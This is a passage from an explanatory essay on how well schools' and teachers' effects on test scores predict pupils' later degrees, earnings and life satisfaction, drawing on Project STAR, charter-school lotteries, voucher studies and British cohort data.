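Schools' effects on tenth-grade scores explained only part of these differences. After a correction for noise, they had a correlation of 0.58 with schools' effects on four-year degrees and 0.29 with their effects on earnings. Effects on scores therefore account for about 34 per cent of the variation in effects on degrees and 8 per cent of the variation in effects on earnings (the squares of the correlations). A parent who chose a school by its effect on scores would on average choose one that was good for earnings, but would pass over many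 that were better.

| School's effect on | Correlation with effect on degrees | Correlation with effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth-grade scores | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Plans to attend a four-year college | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Attendance and suspensions | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The best guide to later outcomes here is how far a school raises its pupils' plans for college, which Massachusetts recorded in a questionnaire. Those plans would make a poor target, because pupils could easily give whatever answer their school wanted. Behaviour is no better a guide than test scores here, although it was better in most of the studies of teachers.

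Mbekeani and colleagues found that schools one standard deviation better at raising scores increased their pupils' earnings by 3.1 per cent. The figure falls to 1.5 per cent after controlling for the schools' effects on college plans, attendance and progress through the curriculum. Also controlling for their effect on college graduation lowers it to 1.1 per cent, which is not clearly different from zero. Higher scores therefore seem to raise pay mostly by helping pupils get degrees. As with the GED, we cannot tell from the records how much of that gain comes from skills and how much from the certificate.

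The estimated share of 8 per cent could be too low. About 30 per cent of the pupils have no recorded earnings, often because they left the state. If some schools attract pupils whose family connections raise their earnings but not their scores, those schools' effects on earnings will look larger than they are, and scores will seem to explain less of them. Controlling for parents' education barely changed the estimates, but lotteries for places at popular schools offer a stronger test. The school's effect also includes the influence of classmates. Pupils whose classmates were one SD more advantaged earned 3.7 per cent more.

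These schools were already under some pressure over scores because the federal No Child Left Behind Act had made test results the basis for judging schools. Scores were still linked to later outcomes, but without similar records from before the law, no one can tell whether the links had weakened. Preeya Mbekeani says in a Harvard Gazette interview, *How high school shapes future success*, that the study does not address the use of tests for accountability.

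Jackson and colleagues studied high schools in Chicago, where pupils answer surveys about their social and emotional development, including how hard they work and how well they get on with others. Mbekeani and colleagues report that, in this study, a school's effect on this development predicted what its pupils did after high school better than its effect on test scores did. A later paper by Jackson's group found that high schools with higher test-score value-added also raise college enrolment, by 1 to 2 percentage points. Neither Chicago study followed pupils' earnings, so their results can't be compared directly with the 8 per cent estimate for Massachusetts.

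## Lotteries and experiments followed into adulthood

Comparisons between teachers or schools can mislead if their pupils differ in ways that no one recorded. Lotteries for school places largely avoid this problem because winners and losers differ only by chance, so a large difference in their later degrees or earnings probably comes from the school. Some lotteries and experiments are now old enough for researchers to compare a programme's effect on test scores with its effect on adult life.

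### Project STAR at age 27

Project STAR, the Tennessee class-size experiment, randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers to classes between 1985 and 1989. Small classes had about 15 pupils and regular ones about 22. Children were meant to stay in the same type of class from kindergarten, at about age five, to the end of third grade, when everyone returned to regular classes. *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2010) traced 95 per cent of the pupils in US tax records.

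Small classes raised end-of-year scores by 4.8 percentile points, but the difference was no longer statistically clear by eighth grade. At age 20, pupils from small classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be in college (the average rate was 26.4 per cent). The researchers found no clear effect on earnings at 27, but their estimate was imprecise and they could easily have missed a modest effect. Among pupils with similar parents, each extra percentile point in kindergarten went with $94 more in yearly earnings, so a gain of 4.8 points would predict about $450 more a year, or 3 per cent of average pay.

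Chetty and colleagues compared all the classes, whatever their size, to study larger differences. They rated each child's class by how well the other children in it scored at the end of the year, which reflects the teacher, the classmates and any luck the whole class shared. Pupils whose kindergarten class was one SD better scored 6.3 percentile points higher that year and 1.5 points higher in first grade. By fourth grade their scores were no longer clearly higher. Yet at 27 they earned $483 (about 3 per cent) more a year.

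Kindergarten scores would have predicted a gain of $588, which is fairly close. Fourth-grade scores would have predicted less than $50, so a researcher who waited for a more settled result would have concluded that good kindergarten classes were almost worthless. These findings seem to conflict with the study of a large urban district in which only teachers' lasting effects on scores predicted graduation. One possible reason is that Tennessee's regular testing programme did not cover the early grades. Only children in the experiment took the early-grade tests, so their teachers probably had less reason to drill for them.

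An able child can raise classmates' scores and later earn well, which would make good classes look more valuable than they are. Chetty and colleagues calculate that this could account for at most $9 of the $57 in yearly earnings associated with each percentile point of class quality. They also estimate how much classes differ in their total effect on earnings, including effects unrelated to scores. A class one standard deviation better on this broader measure raised yearly earnings by about $1,500, or nearly 10 per cent. Effects on scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in classes' total effects.

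### Preschool programmes

Several preschool programmes have also affected adult life after their effects on tests had faded. The Perry Preschool experiment in Ypsilanti, Michigan, began in 1962 with 123 Black children from poor families. Those who attended the preschool soon had higher IQs than the control group, but most of the advantage disappeared within a few years. At 40 their median earnings were $20,800 a year, compared with $15,300 for the control group, and fewer of them had long arrest records. These differences are large, but a few unusual lives can shift averages substantially in such a small group.

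The economist David Deming studied Head Start, the US government's large preschool programme for poor families, by comparing children who attended with siblings who did not. The attenders' lead in test scores shrank by more than half by early adolescence, but as young adults they did better on a combined measure that included schooling, health and crime. When other researchers later made the same comparison for children born more recently, most of the estimated effects were negative. Sibling comparisons are also weaker evidence than a lottery, because parents may have had reasons for sending one child and not the other.

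Boston and Tennessee both had more preschool applicants than places and used random assignment. In Boston, attending a public preschool had no detectable effect on later state test scores but raised the share of pupils who went straight to college by about 8 percentage points. Children in Tennessee's programme were ahead at first, but by third grade they scored below the control group on state tests. By sixth grade they were further behind and had more disciplinary problems. The Tennessee study had followed its 2,990 children only to about age 12, too early to tell whether benefits would appear later, as they did in Boston. If such benefits come through better habits, though, the increase in disciplinary problems is a reason to doubt that they would.

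### Why benefits might return

As in the studies of teachers, one explanation is that good classes build habits that tests miss. Teachers rated some Project STAR pupils in fourth and eighth grade on behaviour such as effort, initiative and annoying others. Pupils from better kindergarten classes got better ratings in both grades, even though their test scores were no longer clearly higher. These ratings also predicted earnings among pupils with equal scores. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, non-cognitive skills explained more of the rise in earnings than test scores did.

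The measured habits do not explain most of the earnings gain, however. Each percentile point of class quality raised the fourth-grade ratings by 0.15 points, and each rating point was associated with $88 more in yearly earnings. Multiplying the two gives $13, about a quarter of the actual gain of $53 for children who joined the experiment in kindergarten. The true share could be larger, because a teacher's rating is a rough measure, or smaller, if part of the $88 comes from pupils' families.

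Fade-out may also arise because researchers express scores in standard deviations (SDs), which can grow as children get older. Suppose a programme puts children two months ahead in reading. If the SD is four months in kindergarten, that lead is 0.5 SD. If the SD has grown to 16 months by eighth grade, the same two-month lead is only 0.125 SD. If this explains fade-out, each point on a later test should be worth more in earnings, and the predicted gain in dollars should not shrink. In Tennessee, the predicted gain fell from $588 to less than $50, so this cannot be the main explanation there.

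An early lead might also help even if classmates soon catch up. A child who reads well at six may avoid repeating a year or gain lasting confidence. The higher score would then reflect something that helped, and teaching early reading faster might be worthwhile by itself. If habits explain the benefit instead, faster teaching might do little for later life. Project STAR cannot separate these explanations because its good classes improved both scores and habits.

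### Charter school lotteries in Massachusetts

Charter schools are publicly funded American schools that operate independently of the local school district. Authorities review them regularly and can close them. *Different Paths to College Success* (Cohodes and Pineda, 2026) uses admission lotteries to compare urban and nonurban charter schools in Massachusetts. Cohodes and Pineda's working paper, *Diverse Paths to College Success* (2024), covers 15 urban and nine nonurban schools, whose applicants were due to finish high school between 2006 and 2018.

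Most of the urban schools followed the "No Excuses" model, with long school days, strict discipline, tutoring and frequent checks on teaching. Their applicants were mainly Black or Latino and started with test scores about 0.4 SD below the state average. The nonurban schools varied more, and some specialised in the arts or taught through projects. Nine in ten of their applicants were white, and they started roughly 0.4 SD above the average.

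Some lottery winners go to another school, and some losers get into a charter school later. Cohodes and Pineda therefore divide the difference in outcomes between winners and losers by the difference in the share who attended a charter school. If an offer raises attendance by 50 percentage points and the share who earn a degree by two points, attending raises the chance of a degree by four points. The table shows the effects of attending, with 95 per cent margins of error calculated from the standard errors.

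| Outcome | Urban charter schools | Nonurban charter schools |
|---|---|---|
| Maths score after two years | +0.46 SD (±0.08) | −0.11 SD (±0.12) |
| English score after two years | +0.30 SD (±0.08) | −0.14 SD (±0.10) |
| Took an Advanced Placement (college-level) exam | +13 points (±4) | −28 points (±6) |
| Finished high school on time | −7 points (±5) | −2 points (±5) |
| At a four-year college two years after high school | +8 points (±5) | +11 points (±7) |
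| Bachelor's degree six years after high school | +4.1 points (±4.3) | +10.4 points (±7.4) |

At the urban schools, test scores and college outcomes both rose, although the margin of error for the effect on bachelor's degrees just includes zero. In the urban comparison group, 23 per cent earned a degree. At the nonurban schools, scores fell slightly, while the share earning a degree rose from 50 to about 61 per cent. The estimated effect on degrees was more than twice as large as at the urban schools, but the 6-point difference between the two effects is uncertain, with a margin of error of almost 9 points. The nonurban fall in maths scores could also be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the fall in English scores and the rise in degrees.

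Judged by their effect on test scores, the nonurban charter schools would have seemed harmful. Their pupils took fewer Advanced Placement exams, mainly because the schools offered fewer such courses. Yet more of them went to highly competitive colleges, and among students who enrolled at a four-year college, former charter pupils were more likely to graduate. The schools were small, averaging about 435 pupils, compared with more than 2,000 at other nonurban public schools. The lotteries cannot show whether size, teaching methods or classmates made the difference.

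Missing pupils are a more serious concern. Children who won an immediate offer from a nonurban charter school were 5.6 percentage points more likely than losers to appear in the state's ninth-grade records, perhaps because some losers moved to private schools. Cohodes and Pineda exclude everyone missing from those records. Including them and assuming that they earned no degree increases the estimated effect on degrees. But many children who leave for private schools earn degrees. If all the extra missing losers earned one, the estimated effect would fall by about half, by a rough calculation.

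Results vary elsewhere. Cohodes and Pineda cite a national lottery study of charter middle schools that found no effect on college enrolment or graduation. The study also found no relation between a school's effect on test scores and its effect on college outcomes.

### The Hitt, McShane and Wolf dispute

In *Do Impacts on Test Scores Even Matter?*, Hitt, McShane and Wolf (2018) asked how often such mismatches occur. They collected 39 estimates from studies of more than 20 American school choice programmes, including charter schools, private school vouchers and vocational schools. Each study reported effects on both test scores (achievement) and how far pupils went in education (attainment). Some studies used lotteries, while others matched pupils with similar records.

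Hitt and colleagues classed every effect as significantly negative, insignificantly negative, insignificantly positive or significantly positive. Effects on English scores and high school graduation fell into the same category in 13 of 34 cases, and effects on maths scores and graduation did so in nine of 33. The researchers conclude that a programme's effect on scores only weakly predicts its long-term effects.

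They also calculated gamma, which measures how consistently estimates with better results on scores also have better results on attainment. It uses every pair of estimates that differ on both outcomes. In the comparison of English scores with college enrolment, the estimate with the better result on scores also has the better result on enrolment in 65 pairs and the worse result in 12, so gamma is (65 − 12) / 77 = 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

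| Later outcome | Number of estimates | Gamma for English | Gamma for maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school graduation | 33 to 34 | 0.20 (0.22) | −0.12 (0.24) |
| College enrolment | 18 to 19 | 0.69 (0.19) | −0.06 (0.36) |
| Four-year degree | 11 | 0.81 (0.20) | −0.28 (0.46) |

The figures for English and college are high for a review that found almost no relation. Patrick Wolf, one of its authors, accepts a relation only if gamma is positive and a chi-squared test is significant. Only the relation between English scores and degrees met both conditions. But the chi-squared test doesn't take account of the order of the categories, so a small mismatch counts the same as a complete reversal. By gamma alone, effects on English scores also predicted effects on college enrolment. With so few estimates, some from the same group of schools, neither result is secure. The maths figures are too imprecise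 to rule out a moderate relation in either direction.

Michael Petrilli, president of the Fordham Institute, criticised the review in a series of articles in Education Next. In *What Counts as School Choice in New Study*, he objects to the inclusion of vocational schools, selective exam schools and high schools based on college campuses. Vocational pupils spend less time on academic subjects, so they might finish school more often without scoring higher. Almost all pupils admitted to exam schools would graduate anyway. Without these programmes, 76 per cent of the effects on English and maths scores were positive, as were 77 per cent of those on high school graduation.

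In *A Flawed Critique of Our School Choice Achievement-Attainment Divide Study*, Wolf replied that similar totals do not mean that the same programmes did well on both outcomes. A forecaster who correctly predicts the number of rainy days in a year may still be wrong about which days most of them are. Wolf also repeated the tests on Petrilli's smaller set of programmes and found no reliable relation. But only seven or eight of those studies covered college enrolment, so the tests had little chance of detecting one.

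Petrilli also objected to the review's use of statistical significance. Under its coding, a programme with an insignificant gain in scores and a significant gain in graduation counts as a mismatch, although both effects are positive. In *A Closer Look at “Mismatch” in School Choice Studies*, he therefore compares only whether effects are positive or negative. The signs match in 16 of 22 studies for English and high school graduation, in 13 of 20 for maths and graduation, and in every study for college enrolment. Wolf objects that an insignificant positive effect may really be zero or negative. Hitt and colleagues also tried treating all insignificant effects as zero, and their results hardly changed.

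Petrilli's matches are weaker evidence than they look, because many signs will agree by chance when most effects are positive. In the maths comparison, 15 of the 20 effects on scores and 16 of the 20 effects on graduation were positive. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of matches would be 20 × (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20) = 13, exactly the number he found. For English, chance alone would give about 13 matches, and he found 16. The agreement on college enrolment was perfect because the only programme that lowered English scores was also the only one that lowered enrolment, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

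Petrilli also distrusts high school graduation as an outcome, because schools can raise graduation rates by lowering their standards. *Evaluating the Impact of School Choice on Short- and Long-Term Outcomes* mentions "credit recovery" courses, which let pupils make up for classes they have failed. Wolf answers that effects on graduation predicted effects on college enrolment better than test scores did. But in Texas, whether test scores matched later outcomes depended on the outcome chosen. Hitt and colleagues report that charter schools outside the No Excuses group lowered scores but raised high school graduation. According to Cohodes and Pineda, later research by the same economists found that these schools also reduced enrolment at four-year colleges, which agrees with the fall in scores.

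Other critics found mistakes in the review. Lubienski and Brewer (2018), in *NEPC Review*, point out that its totals do not always match its descriptions of the studies, and that it swapped the English and maths results for one group of charter schools. They also accuse supporters of school choice of "moving the goalposts", since many had relied on test scores until large voucher programmes began to lower them. A few coding errors would probably not change the results for high school graduation, but they could matter for degrees, which have only 11 estimates.

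### How noise can hide a correlation

Even if effects on scores and attainment were closely related, a count of matching signs might not show it. Each study reports a programme's true effect plus an error from the luck of which pupils it followed. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true effects, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score effects × reliability of attainment effects)

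Reliability here is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences between programmes. If the true correlation is 0.8 and half the variation in each set of estimates is error, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4.

Reducing the estimates to plus and minus signs loses still more information. If effects follow bell curves centred on zero, and r is the observed correlation, two signs match with probability

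1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

If estimated effects on test scores and later outcomes correlate at r = 0.4, their signs should match in 63 per cent of studies, compared with 50 per cent if they were unrelated and 80 per cent if researchers could see the true effects. In 22 studies, that means about 14 matches instead of 11. A standard one-sided test requires at least 16 matches to rule out chance, and with r = 0.4 there would be that many only about a quarter of the time. The review would therefore usually fail to detect a strong relation. The problem is worse if most programmes have positive effects, because the signs then vary less.

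Errors can also create false agreement. If lottery winners happen to be unusually able, they will probably score higher and go further in education, even if the school does nothing for them. A better analysis would use the size and standard error of every effect and allow for errors shared within a study. Hitt and colleagues could not do this because some studies did not report enough detail.

The review is therefore weak evidence that effects on scores and attainment are unrelated. The nonurban schools in Massachusetts are stronger evidence that the two can move in opposite directions, though nine schools are too few to establish how often this happens. Petrilli warns in *Are There Schools of Choice That Hurt Test Scores* that results for whole programmes may not hold for single schools. The warning applies here too because the Massachusetts figures are averages, and the schools that lowered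 scores most may not be the ones that raised degree attainment most.

### Vouchers in Ohio and elsewhere

Test scores and later outcomes also appear to diverge in EdChoice, an Ohio voucher programme. A 2025 study by Matthew Chingos, David Figlio and Krzysztof Karbownik followed more than 6,000 pupils who first used the vouchers between 2008 and 2014. *Ohio's School Choice Success Story* (2025), a Wall Street Journal editorial, reports that they were 15 percentage points more likely to attend college than similar pupils in public schools, and nine points more likely to graduate. Yet two of the researchers had found in 2016 that the vouchers lowered test scores, especially in maths.

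The Ohio researchers had no lottery for voucher users, so they matched pupils on earlier test scores and background. In *About That Urban Institute Voucher Study* (Welner and Cowen, 2025), Josh Cowen, a prominent critic of vouchers, explains why this may not be enough. To use a voucher, a family must find a private school, apply, get in and sometimes pay extra fees. Applying to college takes similar skills, which earlier test scores may not reflect. Cowen led a similar study of Milwaukee in 2013 and says it had the same weakness.

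The fall in test scores among Ohio's voucher pupils is more certain than the gain in college attendance, because pupils have test scores from before they received a voucher but no similar baseline for college. The mismatch between the two results may therefore be smaller than it seems.

Hitt and colleagues report that vouchers awarded by lottery in Washington, DC, produced a significant rise in high school graduation but no significant gain in test scores. A later comparison of lottery winners and losers found no clear effect on college enrolment. Florida's private school scholarship programme was studied without a lottery. Education Next's *What Have We Learned From Three Studies of Private School Choice?* reports that the programme increased college enrolment, mostly at two-year colleges, but had little or no effect on how many students earned two-year degrees.

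### College as a stand-in for welfare

College attendance is closer to adult life than a test score is, but it is still a proxy for welfare. Cohodes and Pineda note that Americans with a bachelor's degree earn 75 per cent more than those with only a high school diploma. If the degree caused the whole difference, ten extra graduates per hundred pupils would raise the group's average income by 7.5 per cent of a high school graduate's pay. The true gain is probably smaller, because graduates also tend to have had higher scores and richer parents. Some of it may also be income that other applicants would have earned in the same jobs.

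College enrolment is a weaker sign of long-run welfare than a degree, because someone who starts college and leaves early may have lost years of pay and taken on debt. Cohodes and Pineda point out that even being at college five or six years after high school is hard to interpret, since it may mean progress towards a degree or a delay in starting work.

Effects on attainment and earnings can also differ. Career academies, small vocational programmes within American high schools, raised later earnings in a lottery study, although Hitt and colleagues list no significant effects on scores, high school graduation or college. In Texas, No Excuses charter schools raised scores and four-year college enrolment but had little detectable effect on earnings, while the other charter schools lowered all three.

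A college degree has one advantage over a high school diploma as a measure of schools, because high schools award the diplomas themselves and colleges award the degrees. It takes about a decade to learn whether an 11-year-old will earn a degree, though, and the result reveals little about the person's life outside work. The tax records in the Tennessee study cover more, including home ownership, retirement savings and marriage, and pupils from small classes did better on an index of such outcomes. But the records don't measure how satisfied people are with their lives.

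## Surveys of happiness in school and in adult life

Researchers have to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives to find out. In Britain, they have asked people whose development had been recorded in surveys since birth. This lets them compare school performance with other childhood predictors of a satisfying life.

### Childhood predictors of life satisfaction

*What predicts a successful life?* (Layard, Clark and colleagues, 2014) uses the British Cohort Study, which follows people born in one week of March 1970. At 34, participants rated from 0 to 10 how satisfied they were with the way their lives had turned out. The study also has measures of their emotional health, conduct and intellectual performance at ages 5, 10 and 16. Questions about worry, unhappiness, fears and sleeplessness measured emotional health, and questions about fighting, stealing, lying and bullying measured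 conduct. The measures of intellectual performance were a design-copying test at 5, an ability test at 10 and, at 16, whether the child had passed any exam at GCSE level (the exams English pupils take at that age).

They combined the results from the three ages and put all the predictors into one equation, so each figure in the table compares people who are alike on the other measures. The last column also controls for adult income, education, employment, criminal record, partnership and health.

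| One SD more of | Difference in life satisfaction at 34 | The same in points (0 to 10) | Difference with adult circumstances held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional health | 0.174 SD | 0.33 | 0.098 SD |
| Good conduct | 0.085 SD | 0.16 | 0.052 SD |
| Family's economic position | 0.055 SD | 0.10 | 0.025 SD |
| Intellectual performance | 0.045 SD | 0.09 | −0.035 SD |
| Family's psychological and social state | 0.030 SD | 0.06 | 0.024 SD |

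The conversion to points uses the standard deviation of 1.9 that *The Key Determinants of Happiness and Misery* (Clark, Flèche and colleagues, 2017) gives for this cohort.

Children's emotional health has almost four times the weight of their intellectual performance in predicting life satisfaction at 34, but neither predicts much of it. Everything the researchers knew about the children and their families explained about 7 per cent of the variation. Layard and colleagues also stress that these are predictions rather than causal effects. They had no genetic data, for example, and the same genes might make someone anxious at ten and dissatisfied at 34.

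Children who did well intellectually tended to get more education, higher incomes and better health, and they were more likely to have a partner. The last column removes those benefits by comparing people who ended up in similar circumstances. Its small negative figure for intellectual performance could easily be due to chance, and it does not mean that clever children grow up unhappy. The first column is more useful for judging schools, because a pupil who gets a better job by doing well at school has gained from it.

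Even the first column may leave out some of the benefit. If success in class makes a child less anxious, the equation counts that gain as an effect of emotional health. The column could also overstate the benefit, since an anxious child may do badly in tests. In Norway, Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, studied 272,351 men who had taken ability tests for military service at about 18. Those with lower scores and less schooling had more mental illness as adults, according to Petrova (2026), in *Higher intelligence in adolescence linked to lower mental illness risk in adulthood*. The Norwegian study doesn't establish causation either, but it suggests that treating ability and emotional health as competing influences is too simple.

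### How measurement error affects the ranking

Random error in the life-satisfaction ratings weakens every predictor by the same proportion, so it does not change their ranking. Frijters, Johnston and Shields (2014), in *Does childhood predict adult life satisfaction?*, estimate that only 30 to 45 per cent of the variation in adult life satisfaction is permanent. The rest is temporary, and no childhood measure could be expected to predict it. But childhood circumstances explained only about 15 per cent of the permanent part.

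Error in a childhood measure mainly weakens that measure as a predictor. The intellectual measure at 16 was very crude because it grouped pupils who had one bare pass with pupils who had top marks in everything. By contrast, the measure of emotional health at that age used 22 questions to the child and eight to the mother.

The gap is considerably smaller with a better measure of academic success. When Clark and colleagues used each person's highest qualification, they found a coefficient of 0.068, about two-thirds of the 0.101 for emotional health and behaviour at 16 combined. This comparison may slightly overstate the importance of schoolwork, because some people earned their highest qualification as adults, and getting one takes persistence as well as knowledge.

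The figure for emotional health may also be too high because of how people answer surveys. Information up to age 10, when mothers answered the questions about feelings, explained only 2.7 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction. The share rose to 7.1 per cent with data from age 16 added, when the children answered most of these questions themselves. Some increase was likely because 16 is closer to 34. But a person who tends to describe things gloomily will probably do so at both ages, which would create a correlation even if the person's life was going well.

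*The Long-Lasting Effects of Family and Childhood on Adult Wellbeing* (Flèche, Lekfuangfu and Clark, 2018) compared this cohort with Britons born in 1958, whose earnings rose with their scores at 16. Emotional health was the best childhood predictor of adult life satisfaction in both cohorts. In the older one, however, intellectual performance came second and conduct had no clear relation to life satisfaction. The measures differed between the cohorts, but the results hardly changed when the researchers dropped the unmatched ones. Since the relative importance of schoolwork and behaviour differed between Britons born twelve years apart, it may well differ in other countries too.

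These weights also don't account for the cost of improving each outcome. If a school could improve its pupils' reading for a tenth of what it would cost to reduce their anxiety by the same number of SDs, reading might be the better investment even with the 1970 cohort's weights. A ministry would need trials of actual programmes to compare the two.

### Do teachers who raise scores make pupils happier?

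Happiness at school matters in its own right, since childhood is a large part of life. *Validating Teacher Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors* (Blazar, 2018) studied it in American schools that had agreed to assign teachers to classes at random. Pupils reported how happy they were in class, how they behaved, and how confident they felt about maths. Because the assignment was random, the differences between classes show that teachers affect their pupils' happiness.

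Blazar describes teachers' effects on happiness and maths scores as similar in size. But his earlier slides on the study report a larger effect on happiness, with a teacher one standard deviation (SD) better raising happiness by 0.34 SD and state maths test scores by 0.13 SD. Both estimates are imprecise because the study included only 41 teachers and 531 pupils.

Teachers who were better at raising maths scores tended to be slightly worse at making pupils happy. In Chalkbeat's *When teachers are better at raising test scores* (2017), Blazar emphasises that this correlation was weak and that some teachers did well on both. He doubts that the popular teachers were just being lazy, for example by showing videos and setting no homework, because pupils were happier with teachers who gave them emotional support.

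The negative correlation describes how two abilities go together among these teachers. Random assignment does not make it causal, so a teacher who learned to explain fractions better would not necessarily make students less happy.

In Britain, *Teacher Quality, Test Scores and Non-Cognitive Skills* (Flèche, 2017) found almost no relation between teachers' ability to raise maths scores and their ability to improve children's emotional health and behaviour. Flèche followed children in and around Bristol and estimated the value-added of their primary school teachers when the children were about 8 and 11. A teacher one SD better at teaching maths raised maths scores by 0.14 SD. On a questionnaire about children's difficulties, a teacher one SD better at reducing emotional problems improved that score by 0.23 SD, and one SD better at improving behaviour improved that score by 0.12 SD. Teachers'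 effects on maths had a correlation of 0.08 with their effects on emotional problems and 0.14 with their effects on behaviour. With a correlation of 0.08, if a head hired only teachers with above-average maths results, about 53 per cent of them would also be above average for emotional health, compared with 50 per cent if the head ignored maths.

These schools did not assign pupils at random, so the evidence is weaker than Blazar's. Flèche estimated the bias from differences between families at up to 15 per cent across schools, but below 1 per cent within a school. Teachers who fill in questionnaires about their pupils may also be rating their own work. Flèche repeated the analysis with parents' answers and found similarly large differences between teachers.

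She also found that teachers who emphasised analysis and independent study tended to do more for pupils' emotional health and behaviour than teachers who concentrated on passing on knowledge, a style often called traditional. This correlation may not be causal, because teachers choose their methods partly to suit the class.

Whole schools may also matter. Using the same Bristol survey, Clark and colleagues report that a child's primary and secondary schools predicted emotional health at 16 about as well as all their measures of the parents combined. Richard Layard, one of the researchers, has written that schools and teachers have a "huge effect" on children's happiness. However, their equation has a separate term for each school, and chance differences add up when there are many schools. If 8,000 pupils attended 400 schools that made no difference, the school terms would still appear to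 explain about 5 per cent of the variation, equivalent to a coefficient of 0.22. Blazar's experiment is therefore better evidence that what happens in school affects happiness.

Ratings of happiness are also hard to use for choosing staff. *Validating Teacher Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors through Random Assignment*, an earlier version of Blazar's work, tested whether ratings from ordinary classes predicted outcomes after schools assigned classes at random. The ratings predicted behaviour fairly well but had no predictive value for happiness. A head who moved a teacher to an unhappy class because last year's pupils were happy might therefore see no improvement. According to a summary, *How teachers affect students' attitudes and behavior*, Blazar considers such surveys unsuitable for official accountability.

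### Competition between schools

The effect of competition comes closer to Goodhart's law, because schools that compete for pupils have a reason to improve the results parents look at. *Smart but unhappy* (Heller-Sahlgren, 2017) examined data on 15-year-olds in 34 rich countries and concluded that competition from independently run schools raises achievement and lowers costs but reduces pupils' wellbeing.

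A simple comparison would not support this, since countries with many independent schools differ from others in wealth, culture and much else. In countries where Catholics once resisted state schooling, more pupils tend to attend independent schools today, for reasons unrelated to how happy or able today's pupils are. Heller-Sahlgren therefore compares countries using only the part of the difference in independent schooling that this history explains.

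The result is causal if a country's Catholic history affects today's pupils only through independent schools. Heller-Sahlgren's statistical checks support that assumption but cannot prove it, because a Catholic past might also have shaped family life or how readily teenagers admit to being unhappy. The data cover a great many pupils but only 34 national histories.

LSE's *Increased access to independently run schools decreases pupil wellbeing* (2018), a summary of the research, lists ways competition may reduce pupils' wellbeing, including more traditional teaching, more homework and lesson time, stricter relations between teachers and pupils, and more pressure from parents. Some of these can help pupils learn but also be unpleasant. In a later report, covered in Tes' *Effective learning ‘can make pupils unhappy’* (2018), Heller-Sahlgren argues that several other ways of raising achievement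 involve the same trade-off.

LSE reports that the benefits of competition outweigh its harms when both are measured in money, but that the harms are greater when measured in adult life satisfaction. This is probably because higher achievement leads to higher income, which is only weakly associated with life satisfaction, while an unhappy adolescence has a stronger association with lower satisfaction.

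Payne (2025) argues in *We used to have it all*, a report for the British think tank the Social Market Foundation, that there is no inherent trade-off between wellbeing and attainment. This is compatible with Heller-Sahlgren's finding, because a school could in principle improve both, as some of Blazar's teachers did, even if competition on academic results usually pushes schools towards homework and drill.

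### Exams and anxiety

PISA also asks 15-year-olds how satisfied they are with their lives and how anxious they feel about school. Teacher magazine reports that pupils who took tests more often were no more anxious about school. Pupils in schools with above-average life satisfaction reported much more support from their teachers.

Neither finding is causal. Unhappy pupils may judge their teachers more harshly, and a school might give fewer tests because its pupils are anxious, which would hide any harm that testing does. The number of tests is also a poor measure of pressure. Weekly low-stakes quizzes may cause less anxiety than one exam that decides who goes to university, so the finding on testing is weak evidence about high-stakes exams.

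Comparing countries' average scores with their pupils' average life satisfaction would not settle the matter either, because countries also differ in wealth, family life and which answers people consider polite. Studying the same pupils before and after a change in an exam's consequences would be much more informative.

### From a better teacher to a more satisfied adult

In New York, a year with a teacher one SD better at raising scores went with 1.3 per cent higher earnings at age 28. How much more satisfied with life should that make a pupil? Clark and colleagues relate life satisfaction, from 0 to 10, to the logarithm of household income. Using logarithms means that the same percentage increase has the same effect for rich and poor. Their slope is 0.16 for Britain and Australia and 0.26 for Germany. If a pupil's household income rises by 1.3 per cent for life, the British figure gives

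0.16 × ln(1.013) = 0.002 points

and the German one 0.003 points. (The researchers label the slopes as partial correlations, but the SDs in their appendix imply that they are points per unit of log income. Treating the British slope as a correlation would give 0.004.)

If a teacher has 25 pupils and each is 0.002 points more satisfied in every year for 40 years, the class gains about two point-years in total, the same as one person being one point more satisfied for two years. Chetty and colleagues estimated that each pupil would earn $39,000 more in total, which comes to nearly $1 million for the same class.

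The estimate is so small because income is weakly related to life satisfaction, with a doubling of income in Britain going with only 0.11 points more. This slope is not a causal estimate. It may be too high, since cheerfulness may itself raise earnings, or too low, because the equation holds health and partnership constant and so leaves out any benefit of money that comes through them. Household income also rises by less than 1.3 per cent if someone else in the household earns part of it.

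Other people's incomes matter too. In the same British data, a one-unit rise in the average log income of people of the same age, sex and region went with a fall of 0.15 in life satisfaction. If better teaching raised everyone's income by 1.3 per cent, the net slope would be 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01, and the gain in life satisfaction would nearly vanish. In Germany the net slope would be slightly negative. The estimates of these comparison effects are imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.14 in Britain, so a sizeable net gain is still possible there.

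The calculation covers only the benefits of extra income. A good teacher might also improve pupils' later health, keep them out of trouble or help them form stable relationships. One way to include these benefits is to estimate life satisfaction directly from scores. In the 1970 cohort, an extra SD of intellectual performance was associated with an extra 0.09 points of life satisfaction, so a teacher who raises scores by 0.12 SD might add 0.01 points, five times the estimate from income. For a teacher who improves emotional health by 0.23 SD, as in Flèche's study, the same arithmetic gives 0.23 × 0.33 = 0.08 points.

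Both of these larger numbers are surrogate estimates and are probably too high. They rest on the assumptions that the correlations are causal and that one year's improvement lasts, but most of a teacher's effect on scores fades. Each coefficient also describes a child's development measured at three ages, and a single teacher can change only part of that development. Still, the estimate for emotional health is so much larger than the one for the income route that a moderate error would not reverse their order.

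Education also benefits other people by reducing crime. Clark and colleagues estimate that each crime reduces the local population's life satisfaction by one point-year, and that people with qualifications one SD higher commit 0.5 fewer crimes by the age of 30. Other people therefore gain half a point-year in total, while the educated person gains about 0.1 points every year, or four point-years over 40 years. Including the effect on crime increases the total benefit by about an eighth.

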